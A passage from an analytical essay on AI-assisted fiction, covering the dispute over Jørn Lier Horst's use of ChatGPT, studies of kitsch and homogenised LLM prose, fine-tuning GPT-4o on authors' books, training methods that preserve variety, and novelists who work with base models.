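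At about the same time, the newspaper Aftenposten reported that its tests with Skrivera, a detector for Norwegian text, had found signs of AI use in six of Horst's recent books. Entangled Text's *A 72.5% AI score for Jørn Lier Horst's bestseller* (2026), on the website of a company that sells AI writing tools, says Skrivera flagged 72.5% of *The Last Case* as probably AI-generated.

Horst defended himself in an opinion piece for Aftenposten, which Gram (2026) quotes and summarises in the commentary *Krimkongen skyter seg selv i foten* ("The crime king shoots himself in the foot"). Horst says he uses ChatGPT to research landscapes, climate, building styles and police work, as he once used Google. He also uses it to revise his language, roughly as he would use an editor or copy-editor, and says that he discusses the text with it, weighs its suggestions and makes his own choices. He maintains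 that he wrote the books himself. His publisher, Bonnier, says he broke no rules. Politiken's *Avisen 'afslørede' bestsellerforfatter i at bruge ai* (2026) reports that he complained of "hysteria" and a hunt for writers who use AI.

Horst's own account therefore establishes that ChatGPT influenced the wording of his books. Nobody has proved how much of the wording it supplied, or that it drafted any passage. The detector scores can't settle this, because a paragraph that Horst wrote and ChatGPT revised might look much like one ChatGPT wrote from scratch.

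The detectors also disagree. Jill Walker Rettberg (2026), in *From action to static descriptions*, reports that Pangram classified 34% of the same novel as AI. That is roughly 120 of the book's approximately 360 pages, compared with roughly 260 for Skrivera. Horst points out that Skrivera also gave his opinion piece a score of 72%. This would show that Skrivera is unreliable if Horst wrote the piece without AI, but not if he revised it with ChatGPT, as he does his novels.

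Norwegian authors disagreed. The novelist Jan Kjærstad spoke of a witch-hunt, while the crime writer Anne Holt argued that keeping stories and language human-made is a matter of values and of survival. Public money is also involved, because the state buys copies of most new Norwegian books for libraries. Gram says this purchase is worth 265,000 kroner for a work of fiction, shared by author and publisher. Under new guidelines, Arts Council Norway will stop buying AI-generated novels unless the AI served a specific aesthetic purpose. That exception could protect a writer who uses a model because its prose is strange, but probably not one who uses it to smooth their prose.

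### From action to description

Rettberg, a professor at the University of Bergen who studies digital narrative, wanted to know whether Horst's use of AI had changed his prose. This is a better question than whether AI "wrote" the novel, because the novel can be compared with his earlier books. She chose two novels from the same series that he wrote well before ChatGPT existed.

She used software to label every word by part of speech and compared the counts. The new novel has more nouns and adjectives, and fewer pronouns and verbs. Several studies have found the same difference between AI-generated and human writing.

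Such counts can reflect a change in storytelling, as two invented sentences about the ferryman's last day show. "He knelt, chipped the ice off the ramp and swore" has three verbs, a pronoun, two nouns and no adjectives. "The ramp lay under thin, grey ice in the silence of early morning" has one verb, no pronouns, four nouns and three adjectives. Both describe an icy ramp, but only the first shows a person doing something.

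Rettberg found this kind of change in the novels themselves. In the earlier books, readers learned about a place from what the characters did there, while the new one appears to have more descriptions of static settings. She considers the increase in passages that don't advance the action one of the most important signs of AI, along with typical AI clichés. She was also amused to see "last" in the title, as it is in so many of the AI-generated stories she has studied. That is hardly evidence, since *The Last Case* is a natural title for a novel about an ageing detective.

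In *the [noun] [verb]s the [other noun]*, Paul Graham Raven highlights two more of her findings: a habit of giving a character two opposite qualities that cancel each other out, and more frequent mention of body parts in Horst's recent books. Raven recognises the first habit in fiction he wrote without any AI. He also suggests that people may pick up such habits from the machine prose they now read, in which case an AI cliché needn't mean that the author used AI.

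The change in Horst's style has other possible explanations. The two older novels date from well before ChatGPT, so his style had years to develop on its own, and he may have had different editors. A novel with less dialogue would probably have fewer pronouns and verbs whoever wrote it. The plot could matter too, because Wisting is looking forward to stepping back from police work, which may call for a slower book than a manhunt would. Two novels are too few to show how much Horst's style normally varies from book to book.

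Running the same counts on every Wisting novel in order of publication could test these explanations. A gradual change that began before 2022 would suggest Horst's style was developing anyway. A sudden change in the first book he wrote with ChatGPT, with no similar change among Norwegian crime writers who avoided it, would be much stronger evidence that ChatGPT was responsible.

Gram concludes from the comparison that even simple language editing by AI affects how an author writes. This assumes that Horst used AI only lightly, but the change could also mean that the editing was heavier than his description suggests. If Horst has kept his ChatGPT conversations, they would show how much editing it did.

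### The kitschier story is often the favourite

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) tested whether ordinary readers dislike this kind of prose, which we can't learn from either dispute. Its 101 participants didn't know which stories came from a model.

They borrow their idea of kitsch from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch draws on emotions almost everybody shares, presents its subject competently and conventionally so that anyone can recognise it at once, and adds little to what we already associate with that subject. They also quote the novelist Milan Kundera, for whom kitsch makes people shed two tears, the first for children running on the grass and the second for how nice it is to be moved by them along with everyone else.

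Klinge and colleagues took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reduced each to its premise and then wrote a new story of the same length from the premise alone. In one original, a man called Tom sits drinking on a park bench. He once stood drunk in a playground, screaming for a missing girl called Bella, and now he has nobody to go home to. In GPT-4o's version, a father called Sam clutches the stuffed lion of his dead five-year-old and finally feels "a flicker of resolve" to change. The new ending fits the *StoryScope* finding that AI stories more often close with understanding or acceptance.

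In a pilot study, 60 people picked the kitschier story in each pair, and 50.7% of their votes went to GPT-4o's. This looks like chance, but people had very different ideas of what "kitsch" meant. For the main study, the researchers therefore had each participant choose one of four definitions and apply it:

| Meaning of "kitsch" | Participants | Votes for the GPT-4o story as kitschier |
|---|---|---|
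| Sentimental or manipulative, with stock emotions | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% |
| Badly written or in poor taste | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky, ironic or for a particular taste | 27 | 42.2% |
| All participants | 101 | 59.5% |

Only the first two definitions match the scholarly idea of kitsch. Participants also said which story they had enjoyed more. GPT-4o's stories got 67% of the votes and a majority in all four groups, even though the human stories had won a competition. Participants who defined kitsch as easy reading preferred GPT-4o's story about 52% of the time when they thought the human one was kitschier, and 80% of the time when they thought GPT-4o's was.

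The study is good evidence that readers found these stories more sentimental and easier to take in, and that most of them didn't mind. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim in its title. The researchers didn't ask about Kulka's last criterion, that kitsch adds nothing to our understanding of its subject. They used only ten pairs of stories and one model, GPT-4o, which was old by 2026. The model was also given premises from human stories, so the study mainly compared execution and didn't require the model to invent anything.

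Klinge and colleagues argue that kitsch is an almost necessary result of how models learn. They say pretraining makes conventional prose likely, and RLHF then rewards whatever people like. Their point about pretraining repeats the mistaken claim that it teaches a model to write the average. Their point about RLHF is more plausible, given the evidence that raters prefer familiar text. But the study included no base model, so it can't show which stage of training made GPT-4o sentimental.

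These participants weren't specialists, and people with literary training may judge differently, as the blind tests of fine-tuned models in the next section suggest. Klinge and colleagues warn against measuring artistic value by asking people which version they like better. They cite an earlier study by Porter and Machery in which readers preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of real poets, largely because ChatGPT's seemed more straightforward.

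### Better stories, and more alike

A story can please each of its readers and still make the stories available to them less varied. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) measured both effects. In the experiment, 293 people were asked to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. The ideas were about three sentences long, and people wrote the stories themselves. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

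Stories by writers with access to five ideas from GPT-4 scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories and 9% higher for usefulness, which covered qualities such as whether a story was fit to publish. Writers who scored lower on a separate creativity test gained the most. But stories by writers who could get one idea from GPT-4 were also 10.7% more alike than unaided stories on the researchers' measure.

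The models and stories in that experiment are now dated, but the conflict between writers' and readers' interests doesn't depend on them. A writer who takes a good idea from a model gets a better story, while everybody who reads widely is worse off because stories become more alike. Horst's use of ChatGPT as a copy-editor could have a similar effect on style. If it improves each book while moving them all towards more description and less action, no single author has much reason to stop using it.

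A simple calculation shows how readers could prefer the conventional story in most pairs and still be worse off with a library of them. Suppose a reader's enjoyment of varied stories averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Conventional stories average 0.46, but because they are so alike, their standard deviation is only 0.3. The reader will then prefer the conventional story in 67% of random pairs, the same share as in the kitsch study. The 0.3 is an invented figure. The table gives the expected enjoyment of the best story in a selection:

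| Stories to choose from | Varied | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.21 |

A reader who can choose from three or more stories is better off with a varied set, even though most of the stories in it are less enjoyable than the typical conventional one. Someone's favourite book is rarely an average one, and a varied set is more likely to contain it. Different readers will also have different favourites. A test that compares two stories at a time, like the kitsch study or the ratings used in preference tuning, shows that conventional stories are more enjoyable on average but doesn't measure the benefit of a wide choice.

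The calculation also assumes that readers can find the story they would like best, which is getting harder. The Week's *When bots write books* reports that more than 4 million books came out in the United States in 2025, 33% more than the year before. About 3.5 million were self-published, though nobody knows how many of their authors used AI. Terje Colbjørnsen, a media researcher at the Norwegian business school BI, warns in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Forsker advarer om at bølge av KI-bøker vil treffe norske lesere* that good human-written books are becoming harder to find among millions of titles. In the example, a reader with time to try only one or two stories does better with the conventional ones. A large number of similar books could therefore make conventional prose a sensible choice for each reader, even though books they would love are still being written.

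## Fine-tuning on books: how far retraining changes the voice

If a model's default voice comes from its training, retraining should change it. Researchers at Stony Brook University and the University of Michigan tested this by retraining GPT-4o on the books of one author at a time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the results with work by writers from American creative writing programmes and reports later interviews with those writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analyses the same comparison with more readers and adds costs and detector scores. The two papers share their texts and expert judges, so they count as one experiment.

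### Imitating fifty authors

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 authors with distinctive voices, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Sally Rooney, and Han Kang. People and models had to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one author. Both received the same instructions, which contained 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage to retell.

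The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. They chose which authors to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 a passage. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages. The 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author.

For the second half of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought the author's e-books, cut them into extracts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each extract. They then trained the copy to produce the original extract from the summary and the author's name. This is ordinary SFT, using a novelist's writing instead of an assistant's answers. The researchers kept the test passages out of the fine-tuning data, though the books may have been in GPT-4o's pretraining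 data. Each copy wrote one passage, which was compared with all three human passages for that author.

The judges read the passages in pairs without knowing where they came from. They chose the better-written one, and in a separate comparison, with the original beside them, the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers served as expert judges but never assessed their own work. The other judges were college-educated members of the public. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model's passage won:

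| Judges and question | Prompted, majority vote | Fine-tuned, majority vote | Prompted, single readers | Fine-tuned, single readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 17% | 62% | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, style | 28% | 81% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 56% | 69% | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 47% | 80% | 51% | 80% |

The majority votes come from Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who had three experts and five general readers judge each pair. The single-reader figures come from the companion paper, which had 516 general readers. Its headline numbers are odds ratios, and they are easy to misread. For the experts' judgements of style after fine-tuning, the ratio is 8.16, which sounds like eight wins in nine. But Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the usual odds. The model's actual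 share was 74%. (The prompted figures for single readers in the table are conversions from these ratios.)

On quality, the experts chose the fine-tuned passage 58% of the time, with an error range of about 52% to 63%. They thought the fine-tuned models were much better than the MFA writers at mimicry but only slightly better on quality. Fine-tuning still raised GPT-4o's score on quality about fivefold, as the experts had chosen its prompted passages only 12% of the time.

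The judges also had to explain their choices. General readers often praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. The experts wrote more about narrative voice, specific images and over-explanation. They agreed with one another moderately well, while the general readers hardly agreed.

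### A birth in winter

In a passage from Han Kang's *The White Book*, a woman of 22 gives birth alone in her kitchen in early winter, and the baby soon dies. The original mostly describes her actions. She boils water to sterilise the scissors, sews a gown, cuts the cord and begs the baby not to die.

The prompted models used many similes and metaphors to describe these events. Claude's winter night is "like a blade of ice", and Gemini's dawn is "a brutal white gash". In GPT-4o's version, steam rises like prayers, pain is like a jagged knife, stillness settles like a shroud, and the baby is a candle in the wind.

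The fine-tuned GPT-4o used one simile, calling a newborn "as thin as a rat". The mother fills "the biggest rice bowl" with water, snips some thread and lies down when she can no longer stand. The passage ends on a short fragment about the cold. It is much closer to the original, and few readers would connect it with ChatGPT. But the mother puts the rice bowl on a gas burner, which is an odd way to boil water. This slip is much like the small contradictions in OpenAI's story.

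The showier style appeared in the human writing too. One writer described the dead baby as "spun out of ice and glass". Several of the people Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed thought that creative writing programmes also make people write alike, and one compared the programmes' "homogenizing impulse" with the voice of AI.

Fine-tuning changed the tone of the prose as well as its metaphors. In imitations of Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction is crude and very online, the prompted GPT-4o compared a man's dull weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. The fine-tuned version's passage included swearing and jokes about sex, and described his friends' supportive replies as a "turbocharged Like button". All three experts shown in the paper preferred the human passage to the prompted one, but preferred the fine-tuned passage to that same human passage.

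### A borrowed voice for $81

The reversal is strong evidence that the default voice comes from a model's training and that more training can replace it. Fine-tuning a copy of the model and generating 100,000 words was also surprisingly cheap, at $25 to $276 per author, with a median of $81. At the rates in the study, an MFA writer would earn $25,000 for that many words, although the model's raw text would still need a lot of work to become a novel. The researchers had more books by some authors than others, such as 22 by Haruki Murakami and two by Tulathimutte, but having more books didn't lead to better imitations.

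In the experts' opinion, GPT-4o did not produce this prose when given twenty extracts and a description of the style. By the earlier distinction, the range was closer to lost than unused. But if $81 of training can restore it, post-training probably changed the model's usual output far more than its abilities.

Fine-tuning also removed most of what detectors pick up. Pangram, the detector at the centre of the Commonwealth prize dispute, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, so the 3% is a single text, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. Even so, a clean result from a detector is weak evidence that a novelist didn't use a model trained this way. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between a high detector score and the experts'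 dislike of a passage before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards.

The comparison was not quite fair to the human writers. The researchers ran the fine-tuned passages through ordinary GPT-4o to correct grammar, typing errors and "awkward construction", and regenerated any passage that omitted details or copied the original. The human passages seem to have had no such help. One imitation of Marilynne Robinson, for example, has "status" where the writer evidently meant "statue". These corrections probably affected the judgments of quality more than those of style, and the experts' preference on quality was already small.

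The writers were also paid to imitate another author's voice, working from a summary of a published scene. Nobody compared the models' prose with the original passages, because judges might have recognised the originals or found them online. The experiment therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author better than talented young writers can over a page or so, but it didn't test whether the model can invent a story worth telling, since every summary came from a published book.

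Fine-tuning replaced one human-derived style with another rather than moving the model toward a non-human voice, and the judges rewarded closeness to the original. A perfect imitation of Han Kang would show no trace of the machine. The voice the model learned was also partly a translator's, because Han Kang writes in Korean and the researchers used English versions by one translator.

A fine-tuned model may have a new voice and still write similar passages each time. Each fine-tuned copy wrote only one passage for the contest, so nobody knows how much a hundred would have differed. The copy trained on Han Kang's books, for example, might have repeated a detail such as a rice bowl in every kitchen scene.

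### Changing what training rewards

Other researchers have tried to preserve a model's range by changing how it is trained. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes two methods that work on preference data and counteract raters' taste for familiar text. DivPO, from Lanchantin and colleagues, selects rare but high-quality answers as the preferred ones. Suppose six ferryman stories are good enough, and five open with a sunrise while the sixth opens with a list of the drowned. DivPO would make the sixth the preferred answer, even if one of the others had a higher score. Chung and colleagues (2025) instead reweight the training objective so that unusual answers count for more.

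Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start much earlier, in pretraining. Their idea is that a story involves a choice of what to write about and a choice of how to write it:

chance of a story = sum over all plans of (chance of the plan × chance of the story given that plan)

Ordinary SFT changes both how the model answers a request and what it writes about to match the example answers. Suppose that in the pretraining text, 40% of stories about a ferryman involve a drowning, 35% smuggling and 25% retirement, while 90% of the example answers are about retirement. After SFT, the model will nearly always write about retirement. Springer and colleagues want the model to learn how to answer a request from the examples while keeping the original 40%, 35% and 25% split.

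Their method has three steps:

1. Before pretraining, another model adds short tags in front of each chunk of text, such as "DOMAIN: literature" and "ACTION: departure". The new model learns to predict the tags as well as the text, so it learns which subjects tend to follow which contexts.
2. During SFT, each example consists of a request, tags for the answer, and the answer. The training ignores the model's errors on the tags and corrects only its errors on the answer. The model therefore gets no direct push towards the examples' favourite subjects.
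3. When somebody asks for a story, the model first writes some tags of its own, drawn at random according to their probabilities, and then a story that fits them. Software removes the tags.

To test this, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch and had them write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled eight features of each story, including its location, its genre and the main character's name. The score is the entropy of these labels, which is higher when the stories are spread over more of them:

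| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Standard SFT | Tagged training | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper emphasises the 85%, the best of the three results, but tags helped at every model size. They had to be there from the start of training, since adding them only at the SFT stage left variety close to that of standard SFT. The model also had to write the tags before each story. When the largest model skipped them, its score fell to 7.01.

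To test the cause of the narrowing directly, Springer and colleagues also trained models on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 simple stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With standard SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote stories about fewer topics. Tagged training made the models much less sensitive to the number of topics in the training set. The Olmo studies lacked this kind of retraining.

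The stories are less encouraging. Standard SFT produced a girl called Alice with "a heart as vast as the ocean". A model with tags produced a story about a man called Mir Hussein in Baghdad, which is a fresher setting, but it still opened in "a quiet corner of the world where time seemed to bend". The characters' identities soon get mixed up, and some of that confusion must come from the models' tiny size. The prose is familiar because the tags cover only subjects, places and people, so SFT still determines the wording. Tags for style might preserve a wider range of voices, but Springer and colleagues didn't try them.

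*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model differ from itself. During training, the model answers each request in six roles, which have numbers instead of personalities ("You are role 3"). Leaving out the weights, the reward for each answer is

reward = quality + gate × distance from the most similar other answer − penalties

A reward model scores the quality. The gate is 1 if the answer reaches a threshold based on five answers from the original model, and 0 otherwise, so a bad answer gets no reward for being unusual. The penalties discourage tricks such as switching to another language. The reward uses the distance to the nearest answer because otherwise a sixth, unusual story could raise the scores of five identical ones.

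When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained Qwen model named 40 different ones, up from about 18 before training. On a standard measure of variety in meaning, it scored 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best version of DivPO. The tests covered creative writing, scientific ideas and general chat. If the user leaves out the role number, the model gives a single answer as usual.

This reward is more promising than imitation for producing a non-human voice, because it encourages each role to differ from the others without giving it a human author to copy. But the distance measures meaning more than style, and the quality gate depends on a reward model trained on preferences, so very strange prose would probably fail the gate and get no reward for being different.

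### Too varied as well as too uniform

More variety isn't always an improvement. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September, compare a model's variety with that of the people it is supposed to resemble. Their measure is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

collision ratio = chance that two model answers match ÷ chance that two human answers match

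A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. In the earlier example of the word after "The moon was", the chance that two people would choose the same word is 0.90² + 0.06² + 0.04², or 0.82. For the model that gave "full" too high a probability, the chance is 0.96, a ratio of 1.18. For the model that gave the words equal probabilities, it is 0.33, a ratio of 0.41.

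Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen assistants on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three started out too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, but all four came close to 1 with enough data. They then repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, scoring pairs by similarity instead of exact matches. The models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both directions.

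They also prove that the difference between the two chances can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence, the part of the pretraining loss that a model can reduce. For the model that leaned towards "full", the divergence is 0.09, so the difference can't be more than 0.29. It is 0.15. The guarantee is of little use for whole stories, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 per token, a story of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10, which gives a limit of 3.2, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

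In apparent conflict with this, Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning examples made their models less varied. Both results fit the rule that SFT moves a model's variety towards that of its examples. Survey respondents disagree a good deal, while the answers in assistant training data are much alike. Springer and colleagues also found that larger Qwen and Llama models are more varied than small ones before post-training and generally less varied after it. They suggest this is because larger models fit the narrow examples more closely.

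The September study did not test fiction, but the Olmo base model's overly varied *New Yorker* endings look like the same problem. Fine-tuning the model on the magazine's stories might make its writing less varied and more like the magazine's.

### What better prose would cost a laboratory

If these methods work, why do the big assistants still sound the way they do? A common answer is that laboratories compete commercially on coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and won't give up any of that skill for better prose.

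*Forty Shades of Blue* provides some evidence against such a trade-off. Its model trained for variety scored an average of 10.3 percentage points higher than the original across seven general tests, including school mathematics. The original had its reasoning switched off, and some of the gain may come from the quality reward rather than from variety, but the model still became more varied without scoring worse on these tests.

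Springer and colleagues also report almost no loss. Their largest tagged model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.4% for standard SFT, and scored one point higher on school mathematics. The near-tie depends heavily on one test, a set of yes-or-no questions where the tagged model led by eight points. It was behind on seven of the other eight, usually by one or two points. A company that advertises small gains on benchmarks might mind those losses, and it would also have to tag its pretraining data and repeat the pretraining. Neither study reports a test of coding, the skill that matters most to the commercial argument.

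A laboratory could avoid the trade-off by keeping a separate model for prose. The author-specific copies of GPT-4o cost very little, and fine-tuning them did not change the original model, even if the copies became worse at programming.

Readers' tastes may be a better explanation. In the imitation contest, general readers chose the prompted models' prose over the MFA writers' 57% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. A company seeing these figures may find nothing to fix. But the same general readers chose the fine-tuned prose 70% of the time, so retraining would please both general readers and experts.

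The law could be a stronger deterrent. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that American courts shouldn't treat training on an author's collected works as fair use if the model then imitates that author. They note that some developers already block requests for text "in the style of" particular writers. A laboratory could license the books or use ones that are out of copyright, and train for variety without imitating anyone in particular.

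## Strange prose from base models, and writers who keep the errors

Retraining a model on good books makes its prose more accomplished, but some writers prefer prose with errors and go back to base models, which were never trained to be assistants. One of them is the American novelist Christopher Sorrentino, who describes in *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free* (The Yale Review, June 2026) how language models got him out of several bad years. He had published seven books, but he had given up on one novel and was struggling with another. He thought both novels were skilful but stale and cautious.

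### The arrival of Lance

Sorrentino started in 2022 with InferKit, an online tool that continued whatever text he typed. In one continuation, the narrator remembers a Christmas in London and lists things known, things not known and things the narrator "no longer was interested in knowing", then repeats the list with a father in mind. The passage reminded Sorrentino of the looping comedy of Dostoyevsky and Thomas Bernhard. Early base models fall into such loops easily. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes a model more likely to repeat it.

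His best example comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, before it trained its models as assistants. Sorrentino was writing "Housewife Studies", about a company town where wives submit to their husbands' wills, and had GPT-2 write dialogue for the wives. One speech ended, "And I'm not sorry for what I've done to Lance," though the story had no character by that name. When Sorrentino prompted for more, GPT-2 described Lance as a character's brother, an employee who "did not live up to his promise" and lost his wife.

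Lance is probably a by-product of next-token prediction. After "what I've done to", the sentence needs a person, and almost any first name fits if the model keeps poor track of who is in the story. Readers could therefore trace him to the way GPT-2 works, which is the hardest of the three tests for an alien voice, but only if they had the transcript. In the finished story, Sorrentino built him into the plot as a missing man whose absence affects at least four characters, and many human novels have a character like that.

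The method took a lot of effort. Sorrentino's exchanges with GPT-2 fill more than 80 pages, and "Housewife Studies" is about 20 pages long. After the exchanges, he worked on the structure, pace, dialogue and sentences by hand.

He also uses tuned models. For "Almost Infinite", he suggested to GPT-4 that a competent writer can seat a group of people at a table without fuss, and that doing the opposite would be interesting. GPT-4 wrote about 400 words on a family's holiday meal, which sounded to him like a student imitating Jonathan Franzen. He had it write about 20 versions in different styles, chose eight, and revised them line by line so that phrases recurred. The eight versions run from a text with fake academic footnotes, through a Hemingway pastiche, to something like late Beckett. All of these styles are human, and the story is strange because it puts them in a row.

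For another story, Sorrentino wanted characters who talk past one another, so he asked GPT-4 to complete dialogue as GPT-2 would. This weakens the case for hearing a machine's own voice in GPT-2's errors, because GPT-4 could produce confused dialogue on request, just as it could imitate Hemingway's style.

He wants the "wrong" thing partly because it made writing fun again. He had been trying to anticipate every objection from an imagined reader, and GPT-2 didn't. It once produced a scene of sexual assault that he might have hesitated to invent. He kept the scene and reworked it, and in the final version two characters sell pornography from hidden cameras. The odd sentences also made him look harder at his own, and he stopped explaining his characters' psychology. These are benefits to the writer, and his essay can't show that readers gain as much, but it is unusually clear about what he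 did and what the model did.

### What the editors threw away

People were imitating broken machine prose before most of them had read any. In *Error Message*, a 2026 essay on early AI fiction, the novelist Chandler Klang Smith recalls the "I forced a bot" scripts that spread online from about 2018. The comedian Keaton Patti wrote them without using AI. In one, two characters from the sitcom *Friends* are called Chandelier and Monocle. Smith calls the taste for such mistakes "Something Went Wrong" and traces it in work that did use language models.

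*Bots of New York*, which began in 2019, parodied a photo blog whose subjects talk about their lives. Its pseudonymous creator reportedly used GPT-2 for the monologues and an image generator for the melting faces. It is unclear how the creator prompted GPT-2 or how much they edited the text. But Smith, who has read unsolicited submissions professionally, noticed that the posts were almost never boring and concluded that somebody was picking the best ones.

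K Allado-McDowell, who founded Google's programme for artists working with AI, wrote *Pharmako-AI* with GPT-3, a base model from 2020. The Wire Science describes the book as a mixture of essays, poetry, memoir and science fiction, and Allado-McDowell says in a conversation published by DoubleBlind that it took two weeks. Allado-McDowell would write a passage, let GPT-3 continue it, cut the continuation back and write some more. According to *K Allado-McDowell in conversation with Dawn Chan*, the book prints Allado-McDowell's words in bold and GPT-3's in roman type, so readers can see who wrote each sentence but not what was cut. For their next book, *Amor Cringe*, Allado-McDowell dropped the marking and deliberately lost track of who had written what.

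Beguš (2025), in *Artificial Humanities*, contrasts Allado-McDowell with the German novelist Daniel Kehlmann, who tried to write stories with an earlier model called CTRL. The model kept breaking down, and the collaboration never got far. Beguš thinks Kehlmann wanted a human partner, while Allado-McDowell was interested in how GPT-3 differed from one. She cites the philosopher Hannes Bajohr, who finds it paradoxical that the more people expect of an artistic AI, the more human they imagine it and the less they value it for what it is. Beguš may be right about the two writers' attitudes, but GPT-3 was also a far larger model than CTRL, and Kehlmann might have enjoyed it more.

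Beguš hopes that language models will produce something like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human player would have expected. One weakness of the comparison is that AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, where a win counted however odd the moves were, while a base model learns only to match human text. GPT-3's half of *Pharmako-AI* matches Allado-McDowell's rather well. In a passage about selfhood that Beguš quotes, the two would be hard to tell apart without the difference in type.

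The poems in *I Am Code* (2023) are wilder. Its editors, Brent Katz, Josh Morgenthau and Simon Rich, got access to code-davinci-002 in early 2022 through a friend at OpenAI. OpenAI tuned this model to make text-davinci-002, the model that kept choosing 97. The editors thought code-davinci-002 was "far less trained and inhibited than its chatting cousins". They almost always used a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 256 tokens, according to Hachette Book Group's *code-davinci-002*. They first asked for imitations of famous poets, then for poems in the model's own voice. They say they didn't change a word of the poems. They also say that about 90% of the early output was boring, repetitive or plagiarised, but this didn't matter much because the model produced 60 poems a minute.

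One poem, written in answer to a question about how the model feels about humans, repeats "my creator is dead" over and over, then "HELP ME". The editors found such misery in poem after poem, but the theme could come from the prompts and the editors' selection as much as from the model. At one poem a second, an hour yields 3,600 poems. If only one in fifty were about a tormented machine, the editors would still have 72, enough for a book. The repetition could be the same kind of loop as in Sorrentino's London Christmas, and a temperature below 1 makes loops more likely. *2024/070* (2024), a review on a reader's blog, calls some of the poems quite good but reports trouble getting a sense of any personality.

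Vauhini Vara's "Ghosts" (2021) also contains a loop. Vara gave GPT-3 one sentence about her sister's death and let it finish the story, then started again with more of her own words each time. In the first version, the sister recovers and takes up lacrosse. In another, the narrator keeps repeating "I'm a ghost, and I'm in a spaceship". It is hard not to read the repetition as grief, and it works that way in Vara's essay, although GPT-3 would have looped just as readily on any other subject.

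### Random numbers, hiding places and coffee

These books can't show whether less tuning makes a model more original, because nobody tried the same prompts on a tuned version. West and Potts (2025) made that comparison in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using the base Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and four tuned versions of each. One tuned version was Meta's own, and the other three came from the Tulu project: one trained with SFT, one with SFT and DPO, and one with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

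West and Potts first asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their choices were spread much more evenly. West and Potts then asked for ten numbers at a time. Ten random draws should contain about 6.8 different numbers, and so roughly three repeats, because each of the eleven possible numbers has a (10/11)¹⁰, or 39%, chance of never appearing. The base models most often produced exactly three repeats, but the tuned models most often produced none, which should happen only about once in 650 sets of ten.

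In the games, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played the best reply to its likeliest move. Only an unpredictable player does well against that. For the poems, people on a crowdsourcing site compared four-line verses on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, five by each model on each subject. These are the results for the larger models:

| | Ideal random player | Base | Tulu, SFT only | Tulu, full training | Meta's tuned model |
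|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors, wins minus losses (points) | 0 | −15 | −21 | −34 | −50 |
| Hide and seek, rounds won | 86% | 76% | 53% | 33% | 31% |
| Most original poem (4 contests) | – | 4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant poem | – | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Favourite poem | – | 1 | – | 2 | 1 |

If each model had an equal chance of writing the most original poem, the base model would win all four contests once in 81 tries. That is decent evidence from a small test. The result also fits the idea that raters' taste narrows the prose, since people tended to prefer pleasant poems (a correlation of 0.34) and showed little preference for original ones (−0.08).

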